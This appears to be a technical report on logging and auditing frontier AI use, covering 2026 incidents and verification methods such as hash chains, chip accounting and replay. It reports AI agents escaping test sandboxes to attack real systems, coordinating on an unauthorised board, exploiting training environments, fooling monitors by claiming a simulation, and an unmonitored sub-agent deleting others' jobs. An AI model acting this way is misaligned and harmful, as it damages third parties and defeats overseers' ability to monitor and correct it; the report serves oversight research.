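| Did the run reach the internet? | Yes, from the first connection | Usually, though a reviewer has to tell real addresses from fictional ones |
| Whom did it reach? | An address, which may belong to a hosting company | The names and pages that the model saw |
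| What did it take or change? | The amount of data sent and received | The commands and whatever they returned |
| What had the prompt told the model? | Nothing | The full instructions, including the false statement that it was offline |
| Why did it stop? | Only the time at which the traffic ended | The reason that the model wrote down |

The PyPI incident shows the difference between metadata and content logs most clearly. Programmers' machines connect to PyPI all day to download software, so the connection would have looked routine on an ordinary network. In a sealed environment it was a breach, but the metadata log would not have shown that the model had uploaded something malicious. Investigators needed the transcript to learn that, and to learn that the model had noted early in the run that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real.

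### What Anthropic got wrong with full transcripts

Anthropic had the complete text of all these runs, including the written reasoning, but later withdrew a conclusion it had drawn from that text. In July it wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the simulation, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developer intends). Its evidence was that the models kept describing the internet as simulated.

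Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". In its longer assessment, Anthropic attributes the behaviour to two faults in the models. They tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they were willing to pursue the task even when this could do harm.

Much of the new evidence came from resampling, in which investigators rerun a transcript from a chosen point, changing what the model sees there to find out whether its actions change. Clearer signs that the situation was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, although they should have stopped it if it had attacked only because it thought nothing was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company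 but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Resampling also made the one case that had seemed encouraging look less so. The internal research model had stopped the attack on its own, and in July Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. When investigators reran it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been lucky. Reruns are needed to show how often a model would repeat what it did in a single transcript.

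Other evidence suggested that the written reasoning was unreliable. Investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same tool results without the preceding conversation, and those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Measurements of its internal activity supported the same conclusion, though Anthropic calls that evidence weak.

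A saved conversation may not be enough for a later investigation. To rerun a model from the middle of a session, investigators need the exact weights, the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the text-generation settings. A metadata record identifies several of these by version number. If the developer has deleted the checkpoint that a version number refers to, investigators can read the transcript but cannot test their interpretation of it.

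Automated monitors can make the same mistake as human reviewers. Anthropic tested whether its new offline monitors, which read the models' reasoning, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's statement that its environment was simulated. A check on connections would not depend on anything the model wrote, so it is worth running even where full transcripts exist.

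### Case 2: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and says the agents coordinated it on an unauthorised shared message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also reached the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service.

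OpenAI had evidence of a problem before 7 to 13 July, the period on which METR's investigation concentrated. In late May, about six weeks before that period, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, ten days before the period, a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents using the board, and the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Axios takes this chronology from OpenAI's technical report, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* gives the same account of the May sighting and the June alert.

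Security tools usually work from network and operating-system logs. If this one did, those records were enough to expose suspicious activity early and lead responders to the agents behind it. The failure was in judging how serious the activity was. The messages on the board and the agents' reasoning might have shown what the agents were writing to one another and what they intended to do next, which an alert can't show.

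The lesson depends on how much of that text the on-call staff read. If they judged the alert without reading the text, a rule requiring them to review the transcripts after every such alert would have helped. If they read the messages and still saw no reason to stop, more content would have changed nothing, and OpenAI needed clearer criteria for halting a run. The May sighting suggests that a failure to pass information on was at least part of the problem, since one team had seen forbidden internet access a month before another had to decide whether it mattered.

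OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face only when it contacted the company. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI knew which credentials its agents had used, and Hugging Face knew which ones an intruder had abused. They had to combine this information to link the agents to the attack. A developer's own metadata may show that an agent connected to another company, but the other company's action records are often the best evidence of what the agent did there.

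Transcripts were also relevant to the cause. The Next Web reports that OpenAI found training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Connection logs could not have shown this, because finding it requires comparing what the agents did in training with the scores they received.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, sets out changes to both kinds of monitoring. OpenAI plans to strengthen network protections and alerts for its research systems and to monitor the models' written reasoning. It also plans to create a central process for responding to incidents, which addresses what went wrong in June more directly than additional logging would.

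OpenAI's disclosure also led to questions for Anthropic. US Representative Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive on 2 September to ask whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unexpected outbound traffic before 23 July. He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the evaluation environments, and who was responsible for reviewing them. He wrote that he had asked these questions in August and that Anthropic's reply had not addressed them.

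These are good questions for any auditor because the answers point to different failures. If no network log existed, Anthropic and its partner kept incomplete records. If a log existed but nobody was assigned to read it, the failure was in staffing. If someone read it and saw nothing wrong, the review was inadequate.

Casar also objected that Anthropic had withheld the logs. The company had told him that its production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour, and he replied that nobody outside could evaluate this claim without the logs. Anthropic has since published the transcript of the PyPI incident, so outsiders can now examine one of the seven runs. It has also reported that, in its own test of the claim, the classifiers on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents.

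### Case 3: Contractor traffic without biological safeguards

Anthropic pays contractors, hired through outside vendors, to talk with its models and judge the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on any of these conversations. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The figures come from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

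A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flags. The company still had the transcripts for the period, but it had no derived records: no scores, no list of suspicious conversations and no flagged conversations to send to a reviewer.

Those transcripts made a later review possible. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message a person had sent during the eleven months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered material with both harmless and harmful uses.

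If Anthropic had kept only metadata, it would have known how many people used the platforms and when, but not what they asked. A review in April 2026 would have covered about one of the eleven months if Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 30 days.

Staff read 92 transcripts, all of which the classifier had already flagged, so they could learn about its false alarms but not about the misuse it missed. Random sampling would not help much with misuse this rare. If staff read 3,000 random exchanges and found no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 133,000 of the 133 million exchanges. The company could learn more about what the classifier misses by planting test conversations. The classifier also checked only what people wrote, not what the models answered, so it could have missed a harmless-looking question that received a dangerous reply.

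The Next Web reports that Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. The company also wrote that, given the discovery, other similar problems were more likely, and it raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low". The February report had not considered the feedback platforms.

Metadata could have exposed the gap much earlier than reading transcripts could have. The sample record of session 20931 has a model version field that includes "standard safeguards". If every request had carried such a field, a count would have shown millions of exchanges a month with the biological classifiers off. A count of flags would also have helped, because red-teamers were deliberately writing dangerous prompts on these platforms. A working classifier should have flagged some of them, so months without any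 flags should have made someone suspicious. That check works only if the report lists channels with zero flags, because a report that lists only flags would have left these platforms out.

The same platforms had a second failure, this time in access control. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had obtained an API key, the credential a program uses to reach a model, and had used it for work outside their assignments. The key gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

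This breach resembles a violation of the rule that only cleared staff may query model X, and metadata can test compliance with that rule. A log that matched each key to the models its holder was supposed to use could have revealed the breach at the first query. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the access ran through the vendors' environment, not Anthropic's production interface. As with Irregular's evaluation environments, a log kept only at the developer's main gateway might have missed it.

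### Case 4: The agent that deleted other people's jobs

The same Risk Report describes an incident for which Anthropic had no transcript. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's logging and offline monitoring did not cover this employee's AI use. The agent started sub-agents, which were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic found out about the agents because of the deletion.

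Anthropic believes that the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but acknowledges that it cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

A scheduler normally records which jobs someone cancelled, when, and under which account. These records could support or weaken the company's explanation. If all of the sub-agent's own jobs and every other job with a similar name disappeared within a second, that would fit a single command with too broad a filter. If the deletions were spread over an hour and skipped some jobs, a simple mistake would be harder to believe. But the records would not show what the employee had asked for, what the main agent had told its sub-agent, or whether the sub-agent had checked who owned the jobs.

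A transcript would probably have answered those questions, although Anthropic's experience with the cybersecurity evaluations is a reason for caution about motive. A sub-agent that wrote "I will now delete my old jobs" could have been mistaken, careless or giving a false account. But the transcript would have shown the command, and investigators could have rerun the model from that point with the other jobs' owners clearly marked, to see what it did. Without a transcript, Anthropic cannot test its plausible explanation.

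The incident also shows the weakness of exempting individuals from a log. One employee's exemption covered everything done by that employee's agents and by the agents they started. Exempting autonomous programs that can delete colleagues' work is much harder to justify than exempting a person's conversations, which a company may have good reasons not to monitor.

Anthropic has since added controls that it says would very likely have prevented the incident. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, its post of 31 August, says the company has extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Its longer-term goal, according to a plan quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, is an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic would collect and keep logs of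 all critical AI development and use AI to analyse them for problems caused by people as well as models.

### Logs that nobody had searched

In the evaluation and contractor cases, the evidence existed long before anyone used it. The PyPI transcript recorded the attack as it happened, and a reader could have understood it the same day, but Anthropic learned of the attack only after another company's disclosure prompted it to search. Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The search took about a day to find attacks that had gone unnoticed for up to three months, so the delay in these three incidents was almost entirely because no one had looked earlier.

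Developers would have complied throughout with a rule that required them to keep transcripts but not to search them. Such a rule could even undermine other duties, because a developer that never searches its logs may never start California's 15-day clock for reporting an incident. A reasonable belief that an incident has occurred can also start New York's 72-hour clock, but that may not help, since a developer has arguably learned nothing from transcripts it never read.

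A search also supports conclusions only about the records it covered. In July Anthropic could say that it had found three incidents in 141,006 runs, but not that there had been only three. The January incident was in transcripts the search had missed. Casar asked which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there were no other incidents. An auditor who receives a search result should ask the same questions, and also how the developer chose the records and what it searched for.

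Offline monitoring allows continuous searching without waiting for a scandal. But Anthropic's monitors covered only a small sample of the traffic in which the cybersecurity incidents occurred, and the contractor case shows that a single fault can disable both a safeguard and the record of its alarms. Someone has to check that the monitor is running and still detects what it should.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* provides some encouraging evidence that searches can work. It lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both went beyond its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in the 44 cases took effective steps to disable monitors or erase the evidence from its transcript or other logs, so tampering by agents did not hinder detection in these cases.

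The list can include only incidents that somebody discovered, so an incident in which an agent erased the evidence of what it did would be much less likely to appear there. The deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster were discovered because their owners lost work. If the same unlogged sub-agent had copied a file instead, there might have been no transcript to search and no visible damage to make anyone look for one.

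## Showing that the log is complete and unaltered

An inspector who receives a developer's log needs to know whether any entries are missing and, because the developer also stores the log, whether anyone has changed it since it was written. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work. It describes four levels of audit assurance and considers the top two not yet feasible, including the one at which an auditor could rule out serious deception. For now, an inspector can only make a false log harder and riskier to produce.

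### Looking for missing entries

Finding missing entries starts with an inventory of every route to a model. Every route needs the model's weights, so the developer can begin with the places that store them and list each server, job and outside platform that can load or query a copy. For each route, the inventory should name the log that covers it, who keeps that log and for how long. The incidents of 2026 suggest that a company is likely to forget routes such as a partner's test environments and the vendor platforms that contractors use.

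The inventory is the developer's own claim, so an inspector should compare it with records the developer keeps for other reasons. The storage system can log which accounts read the weight files, and the finance department knows which vendors the developer pays. An account that read the weights but isn't in the inventory points to a missing route. A single coverage percentage, such as the one OpenAI gives for its coding agents, means little unless the reader knows which routes it counts. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* asks developers to report the monitored share of model outputs separately for each type of deployment.

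Within each route, the metadata and content logs should agree. The metadata record of session 20931 lists 14 model requests and 13 tool calls, so the content store should hold 14 requests with their answers and 13 tool results. An inspector can also run the stored text through the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and compare the totals with the logged 412,000 input tokens and 9,300 output tokens. The inspector has to use the logged model version's tokeniser, because the same sentence gives different counts under different tokenisers (*Token-as-a-Utility*, 2026). Some mismatches are harmless. For example, if an employee closes her laptop halfway through an answer, the gateway may count tokens that never reach the transcript. But a sudden rise in mismatches on one route or for one account needs an explanation.

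Two logs' counts can still match when both missed the same session. One fault can easily affect two systems, as in the contractor case that The Next Web reported.

An inspector can expose a shared gap of this kind by planting entries. The inspector sends harmless requests containing a random phrase along each route, at times the developer doesn't know in advance, and later asks for the records. If a route loses a share q of its entries at random, n test requests will reveal the loss with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. For a loss of 1%, 300 requests give a 95% chance of detecting it. The formula doesn't apply to deliberate omissions, because someone who turns off logging for one session of their own will not remove any of the inspector's requests from the log.

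This is ordinary IT auditing. Gomez and colleagues expect its results to stay valid longer than those from testing a model's behaviour, because logging and access controls change more slowly than models.

Developers already plant fake transcripts of harmful behaviour to test their monitors, but GovAI finds the published results incomplete. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many reach a human reviewer after later filtering. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. Someone testing a log should likewise check whether each planted request reaches the last system meant to store it.

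### Comparing the log with hardware use

Counts and planted requests test only listed routes to the model. Comparing the log with chip use can reveal an unlisted route, because every query and job uses chips, and chips are easier to count than prompts.

The simplest check compares the accelerator-hours recorded with the hours available. A fleet of 20,000 accelerators has 480,000 accelerator-hours in a day. If the scheduler's jobs, the model servers, repairs and idle time add up to 470,000, then 10,000 hours are unaccounted for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests measuring active hours with electricity meters on the power unit that feeds each server, and protecting the meters with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. For rented chips, the cloud provider's bill is one figure from outside the company. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper,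 Bailey and Schreier, 2025) calls the cost of such outside services "unambiguous and auditable" even where the compute behind it is unknown.

Hours show that a chip was busy, but not whether the log holds everything the chip produced. To test that, an inspector can estimate how much computing the logged tokens required. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, uses the standard approximation

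operations = 2 × active parameters × tokens.

Active parameters are the weights that a model uses for each token, and the factor of two comes from one multiplication and one addition per weight. The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which is small for short texts but grows with length.

A model with 200 billion active parameters needs about 4 × 10^11 operations per token, so 10^12 logged tokens a day need about 4 × 10^23 operations. An accelerator with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second performs about 2.6 × 10^19 operations a day at 30% utilisation (30% of its peak speed). The logged tokens therefore need about 15,400 accelerators, though this estimate depends heavily on the assumed utilisation.

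| Utilisation | Accelerators needed for 10^12 tokens a day | Tokens a day from 18,500 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18,500 | 1.0 × 10^12 |
| 30% | 15,400 | 1.2 × 10^12 |
| 35% | 13,200 | 1.4 × 10^12 |

Suppose the developer logs 10^12 tokens a day and runs this model on 18,500 accelerators. At 25% utilisation, the logged tokens account for all the accelerators. At 35%, the log is missing 400 billion tokens a day, as many as in 950,000 sessions the size of session 20931. The inspector can't tell from the totals which is true. A developer that logged only half its tokens would be easier to catch, because it would need at least 26,500 accelerators, more than the logged tokens could account for at any utilisation in this range. The check can therefore catch large omissions, but it would miss a single forbidden session.

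Even the range of 25% to 35% is optimistic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts chip utilisation between below 1% and around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. A model can process all the tokens in a prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, but it generates an answer one token at a time, which leaves those units idle while data arrives from memory. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that utilisation can be three to five times lower when generating short texts than when reading them, and *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts utilisation during generation below 10%. An inspector should therefore do separate calculations for input and output tokens.

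Figures that DeepSeek published about its own service, reposted by Atlas Cloud, can be used to test the formula. Over 24 hours in February 2025, its V3 and R1 models handled 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens on an average of 1,814 chips. The system reused stored results from earlier requests for 342 billion of the input tokens, which left 434 billion input and output tokens combined to compute. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 0528 inference benchmarks* gives R1 37 billion active parameters, and V3 is the same size. With a peak of 10^15 operations a second, roughly right for these chips in 16-bit arithmetic, the formula predicts 1,060 chips at 35% utilisation and 1,490 at 25%. The actual average of 1,814 chips implies utilisation of about 20%. An inspector who assumed utilisation of 25% to 35% would have wrongly suspected DeepSeek of hiding work on more than 300 chips.

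Counting the reused tokens as computed would cause the opposite mistake. The logged work would then seem to need between 1,900 and 2,660 chips, more than DeepSeek was using, and a developer could hide other work in the difference. Agents resend much of the conversation with every request, so a log of internal use should count reused tokens separately.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that the inspector assume high utilisation, so that a developer can't gain hidden capacity by running its chips more efficiently than expected. This disadvantages honest developers with inefficient software. If the inspector assumes 35%, a developer that runs at 25% would have to account for 5,300 accelerators that its log doesn't explain. An inspector could estimate utilisation more precisely by timing a known batch of requests on the developer's own machines. But even with an estimate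 accurate to 5%, a developer could hide 50 billion unlogged tokens a day.

How much unexplained computing is acceptable depends on the rule being checked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a data centre operator's argument that too little unexplained computing remains to carry out a violation. This argument works well against a secret training run that would need thousands of chips for weeks. Restricting the links between groups of chips also helps, because the groups then can't join in one large run, however inaccurate the accounts are. Neither approach helps with the rule that only cleared staff may query model X, because a single query can break it.

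*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes using FlexHEG add-ons to replace these estimates with receipts for every workload. The receipts would have to add up to the data centre's total capacity.

### Checking that a chip does the declared work

An inspector can also test whether a chip is doing the kind of work the log records. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 for 23.4 hours while it idled, trained a small model or ran inference. The classifiers built by Rahman and Tajdari and by Gargiulo and Kulp had learned from examples of training, but Kimpson fitted a detector only to the declared work (inference and idling) and had it flag anything that looked different.

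The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When it ran continuously, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if 15,400 chips each raised one every 8.8 hours, they would produce about 42,000 false alarms a day.

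The method also needs an accurate reference recording, which the inspector has to make on the developer's chips. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time, so an inspector would notice the error. Secret training during the recording is much more dangerous. Adding 90 seconds of it to the 28 minutes of recording that set the alarm threshold completely hid one training run and caused no alarms on declared work. Testing the detector with openly run training did not expose the problem, because it still flagged more than 99% of that training.

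Kimpson did not test a developer that adapts its disguises to the detector. A more basic limitation for a log of internal use is that an unlogged query is also inference, so a detector that accepts inference as declared work has no basis for flagging it.

### Detecting changed entries

A complete log is of little use if the developer can edit it before the inspector arrives. The usual protection is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a record of any length into a short string. Changing one character of the record produces a completely different string, and with a good function there is no known practical way to find two records that produce the same string.

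In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from both the entry and the previous hash. Suppose a toy log has three entries, which record 12, 30 and 45 thousand tokens. Each hash is the remainder when three times the previous hash plus the new entry is divided by 97. The first hash is 12. The second is 3 × 12 + 30 = 66. The third is 3 × 66 + 45 = 243, which leaves a remainder of 49. If someone later changes the second entry from 30 to 20, the hashes become 12, 56 and 19. An inspector who wrote down 49 can then tell that something has changed, without having seen any of the original entries. With this toy function, anyone could use a little arithmetic to change the entries without changing the final hash, so real systems use functions such as SHA-256.

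The hash chain protects the log only if someone outside the developer holds the newest hash. A developer with the only copy could change an entry and recalculate every later hash, or delete the latest entries, and the chain would still be consistent. Once the developer has lodged the newest hash with an outsider, such as a regulator, anyone who checks the log against that hash can detect changes to the entries it covers. A developer that lodges one hash a day can still rewrite that day's entries before lodging it.

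Checking a single entry in a long chain means working through all the later ones. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Suppose a log has four entries, A to D. The developer hashes each entry, then combines the hashes of A and B, and those of C and D. Combining these two results gives a single hash, the root, which the developer lodges. To prove later that C was in the log, the developer gives the inspector entry C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The inspector recalculates the root and compares it with the lodged copy, without reading A, B or D. For a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) suggests using chains or trees to bind AI providers to the token counts they charge for, and the same method would suit a log of internal use.

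### Guessable prompts and false entries

A plain hash can reveal a predictable prompt. An outsider who has the hash of a message can hash a million likely messages, such as "continue" or "run the tests again", and look for a match. Metadata is often even easier to guess. There are only 10,000 four-digit employee numbers, and a laptop can hash them all in less than a second.

To keep outsiders from guessing a message and checking it against the hash, the developer can add a salt, a long random number, to each entry before hashing and keep it with the record. With a 128-bit salt, an outsider would have to try up to about 3 × 10^38 salts for each guessed message. Every entry in a Merkle tree needs its own salt, because proving that one entry was in the log can require disclosing another entry's hash.

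The developer can open a commitment only while it still has the record and the salt. After the retention period, an inspector who asks for a transcript can't tell whether the developer deleted it on schedule or is hiding it. The metadata log should therefore include each transcript's deletion date, and the developer should commit to that entry as well.

A commitment can't show that an entry was true when the developer made it. If a gateway records "standard safeguards" for a session that ran without them, the hash protects the false entry as well as it would a true one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes checks for clients of proprietary AI services, makes the same distinction. A matching hash shows that nobody has tampered with the recorded data, but showing that the calculation was correct requires recomputing it.

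Having someone else create the hashes would reduce this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. The taps hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector. The developer keeps the content and has to produce it when the inspector challenges a hash. Optical splitters let the developer check what the taps send, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. The taps also change the timing of packets and rewrite some header fields, because a developer could hide messages in either.

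Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. It would work only if physical monitoring ensured that no cable bypassed the taps. The taps would capture a session between an employee's laptop and the data centre. For an evaluation job running inside the cluster, they would record only what the job sends out, not the thousands of questions it sends within the cluster.

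### Rerunning a sample

An inspector can check whether a logged output came from the model named in the log by running that model again on the logged input. This method, called replay, requires the text, weights and settings, as Anthropic's resampling did. Models normally choose each token partly at random, so the inspector also needs the seed, the number the software used to generate its random choices.

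Even with all of these, a correct rerun may differ from the original. Chips round their results after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and the order depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the chip processes together. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) therefore warns that comparing outputs is not enough. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model always chose its most likely token.

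Karvonen and colleagues developed a test that tolerates these differences. The inspector feeds the logged prompt and answer through the model together, which is faster than generating the answer again. At each position, the test finds the token the model would have chosen with the same seed and measures how far the logged token scored below it. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. A developer using the wrong model or settings would produce larger or more frequent gaps.

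Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three open models with up to 30 billion parameters, measuring how well it separated honest from faulty set-ups with false alarms limited to 1% of honest batches. On closely matched hardware, it detected a model compressed to 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting compression of the model's working memory usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the test allowed for several kinds of hardware, its basic version missed a slight increase in randomness in the largest model. Matching the inspector's hardware to the developer's solved this. They did not test whether the method can tell apart two checkpoints from the same training run, which might be harder than detecting any of these changes.

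A compressed fingerprint of the model's internal state needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit version. But a dishonest developer could write an answer by hand and run it through the right model to get a valid fingerprint. If the developer can't pick the seed afterwards, the seed-based test makes this much harder, because almost every token has to be the one the model would have chosen.

The provider also has to commit to the fingerprints before the inspector asks for them. Otherwise, *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) points out, it could serve users from a cheaper model and answer every inspection from the advertised one. Making these commitments as the model runs need not slow it much. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports overhead of 0.97% for the provider and 0.12% for the verifier on a 13-billion-parameter model, though its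 method does not prove that the whole computation was correct. Full mathematical proofs are far slower. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model of that size, and a long answer takes thousands of passes.

Cankaya's work suggests that inspectors may not have to tolerate any rounding differences. On Nvidia chips with unmodified software, reruns matched to the last bit when the chip type, weights, software versions, division of work among chips and number of requests processed together were the same. The exceptions were a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also reproduced the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, with no differences across 71 million intermediate values in one part of a small model. The experiments covered inference, not training. To use this method, a developer would have to add fields such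 as the chip type, software versions and number of requests in each batch to a record like that of session 20931.

An inspector needs to rerun only a random sample. If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however large the log is. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and sessions of 6,000 tokens, Cankaya estimates that these checks would take about three server processors a day, or at least 30 if they also had to reproduce the chips' rounding. But if only one record in a million is false, the same 3,200 checks have just a 0.3% chance of finding one.

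Replay tests only the model's part of a session. For session 20931, it could confirm that checkpoint 0217 wrote the edit that switched off the monitor. It couldn't show that employee 4471 typed the request, or that the edit took effect, which requires the repository's action record. The inspector also needs access to the weights, which a developer is unlikely to hand over, so the rerun would probably have to happen on the developer's premises or on a secure cluster that both sides trust.

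Replay is impossible with metadata alone because the inspector has no prompt to feed to the model and no output to compare, and a hash of the missing text can't replace either. A developer that keeps only metadata can prove that its log lists checkpoint 0217 and that nobody has edited the entry since the developer lodged the entry's hash, but it can't prove by replay that checkpoint 0217 produced the answer.

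## What it costs to store the logs and to read them

An investigator can replay a session or search for old incidents only if the developer kept the text. At current volumes, storing everything a developer's models read and write is cheap, so cost is a weak reason not to keep it. Having another model read all of that text can cost thousands of times more than storing it.

### A storage budget

Suppose a developer's models process 10^12 tokens a day in internal use, the volume in the earlier hardware example. A token normally takes about four bytes, so a full content log grows by about four terabytes a day. If the developer also writes 100 million metadata records of 500 bytes each day, the metadata log grows by 50 gigabytes a day, so the content log grows about 80 times as fast.

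The total levels off once the developer deletes old records as fast as it adds new ones:

data held = daily volume × retention period in days / compression ratio.

The table assumes that compression shrinks both logs to a quarter of their size and that storage costs $20 per terabyte per month. Both are round numbers that a developer should replace with its own.

| Retention period | Content before compression | Content after compression | Metadata after compression | Monthly cost, content | Monthly cost, metadata |
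|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 120 TB | 30 TB | 0.4 TB | $600 | $8 |
| 90 days | 360 TB | 90 TB | 1.1 TB | $1,800 | $23 |
| One year | 1,460 TB | 365 TB | 4.6 TB | $7,300 | $91 |
| Five years | 7,300 TB | 1,825 TB | 23 TB | $36,500 | $456 |

Fast, searchable storage costs more than this. But even at ten times the price, storing one year's compressed content would cost about $880,000 a year, which is little for a company that trains frontier models.

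Published figures suggest that 10^12 tokens a day is realistic and may already be low. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said that the company's internal developer tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March and more than three trillion in May. At three trillion tokens a day, storing a year of compressed content would cost $21,900 a month. Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about two trillion a day, according to a report by The Information cited in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Meta is a customer of Anthropic, so part of that was not internal use as defined here.

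Individual users can also produce very large logs. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive saying that the company's heaviest user goes through about 100 billion tokens a month. Before compression, that is about 400 gigabytes of text from one person, more than a quarter of the monthly growth in the example company's entire metadata log.

Any such budget soon goes out of date because usage can grow quickly. In OpenAI's research department, the median user's output tokens were 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Fast growth also makes long retention cheaper relative to short retention, because most of the text is recent. If volume doubles every three months, the newest quarter holds just over half of the year's text, so keeping a full year takes less than twice as much storage as keeping one quarter.

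Four bytes per token is far too low an estimate for agents that work by looking at a screen, because a screenshot may count as one or two thousand tokens but take up hundreds of kilobytes. Replay also requires storing the model's weights. A checkpoint with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes and costs $40 a month to store at the assumed price, so a developer that keeps hundreds of them could spend more on weights than on a year of transcripts.

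### How agents inflate the log

Much of the text in a content log may be repetition, because an agent resends the conversation so far each time it calls the model. Suppose a session has 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. The first request contains 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 200,000. A gateway that saves every request in full stores

2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 100) = 10.1 million tokens,

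although the session contains only 200,000 tokens of new text. For a session of n steps, saving full requests takes (n + 1)/2 times as much space as saving only the additions. Doubling the length of a session therefore roughly quadruples its log.

The numbers in this example are close to real use. The median request here has 101,000 input tokens, and SemiAnalysis measured a median of 96,000 for agent requests, according to gentic.news.

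How much more space content takes than metadata depends heavily on how the developer stores requests. At 500 bytes per request, the metadata for the 100-step session takes up 50 kilobytes. The full requests take up about 40 megabytes, 800 times as much, and the additions alone 0.8 megabytes, 16 times as much. The budget's 80-to-1 ratio holds only if the average request has 10,000 tokens and the gateway saves every request in full. If all 10^12 tokens came from sessions like this one, a developer that stored only additions would need 79 gigabytes a day instead of four terabytes.

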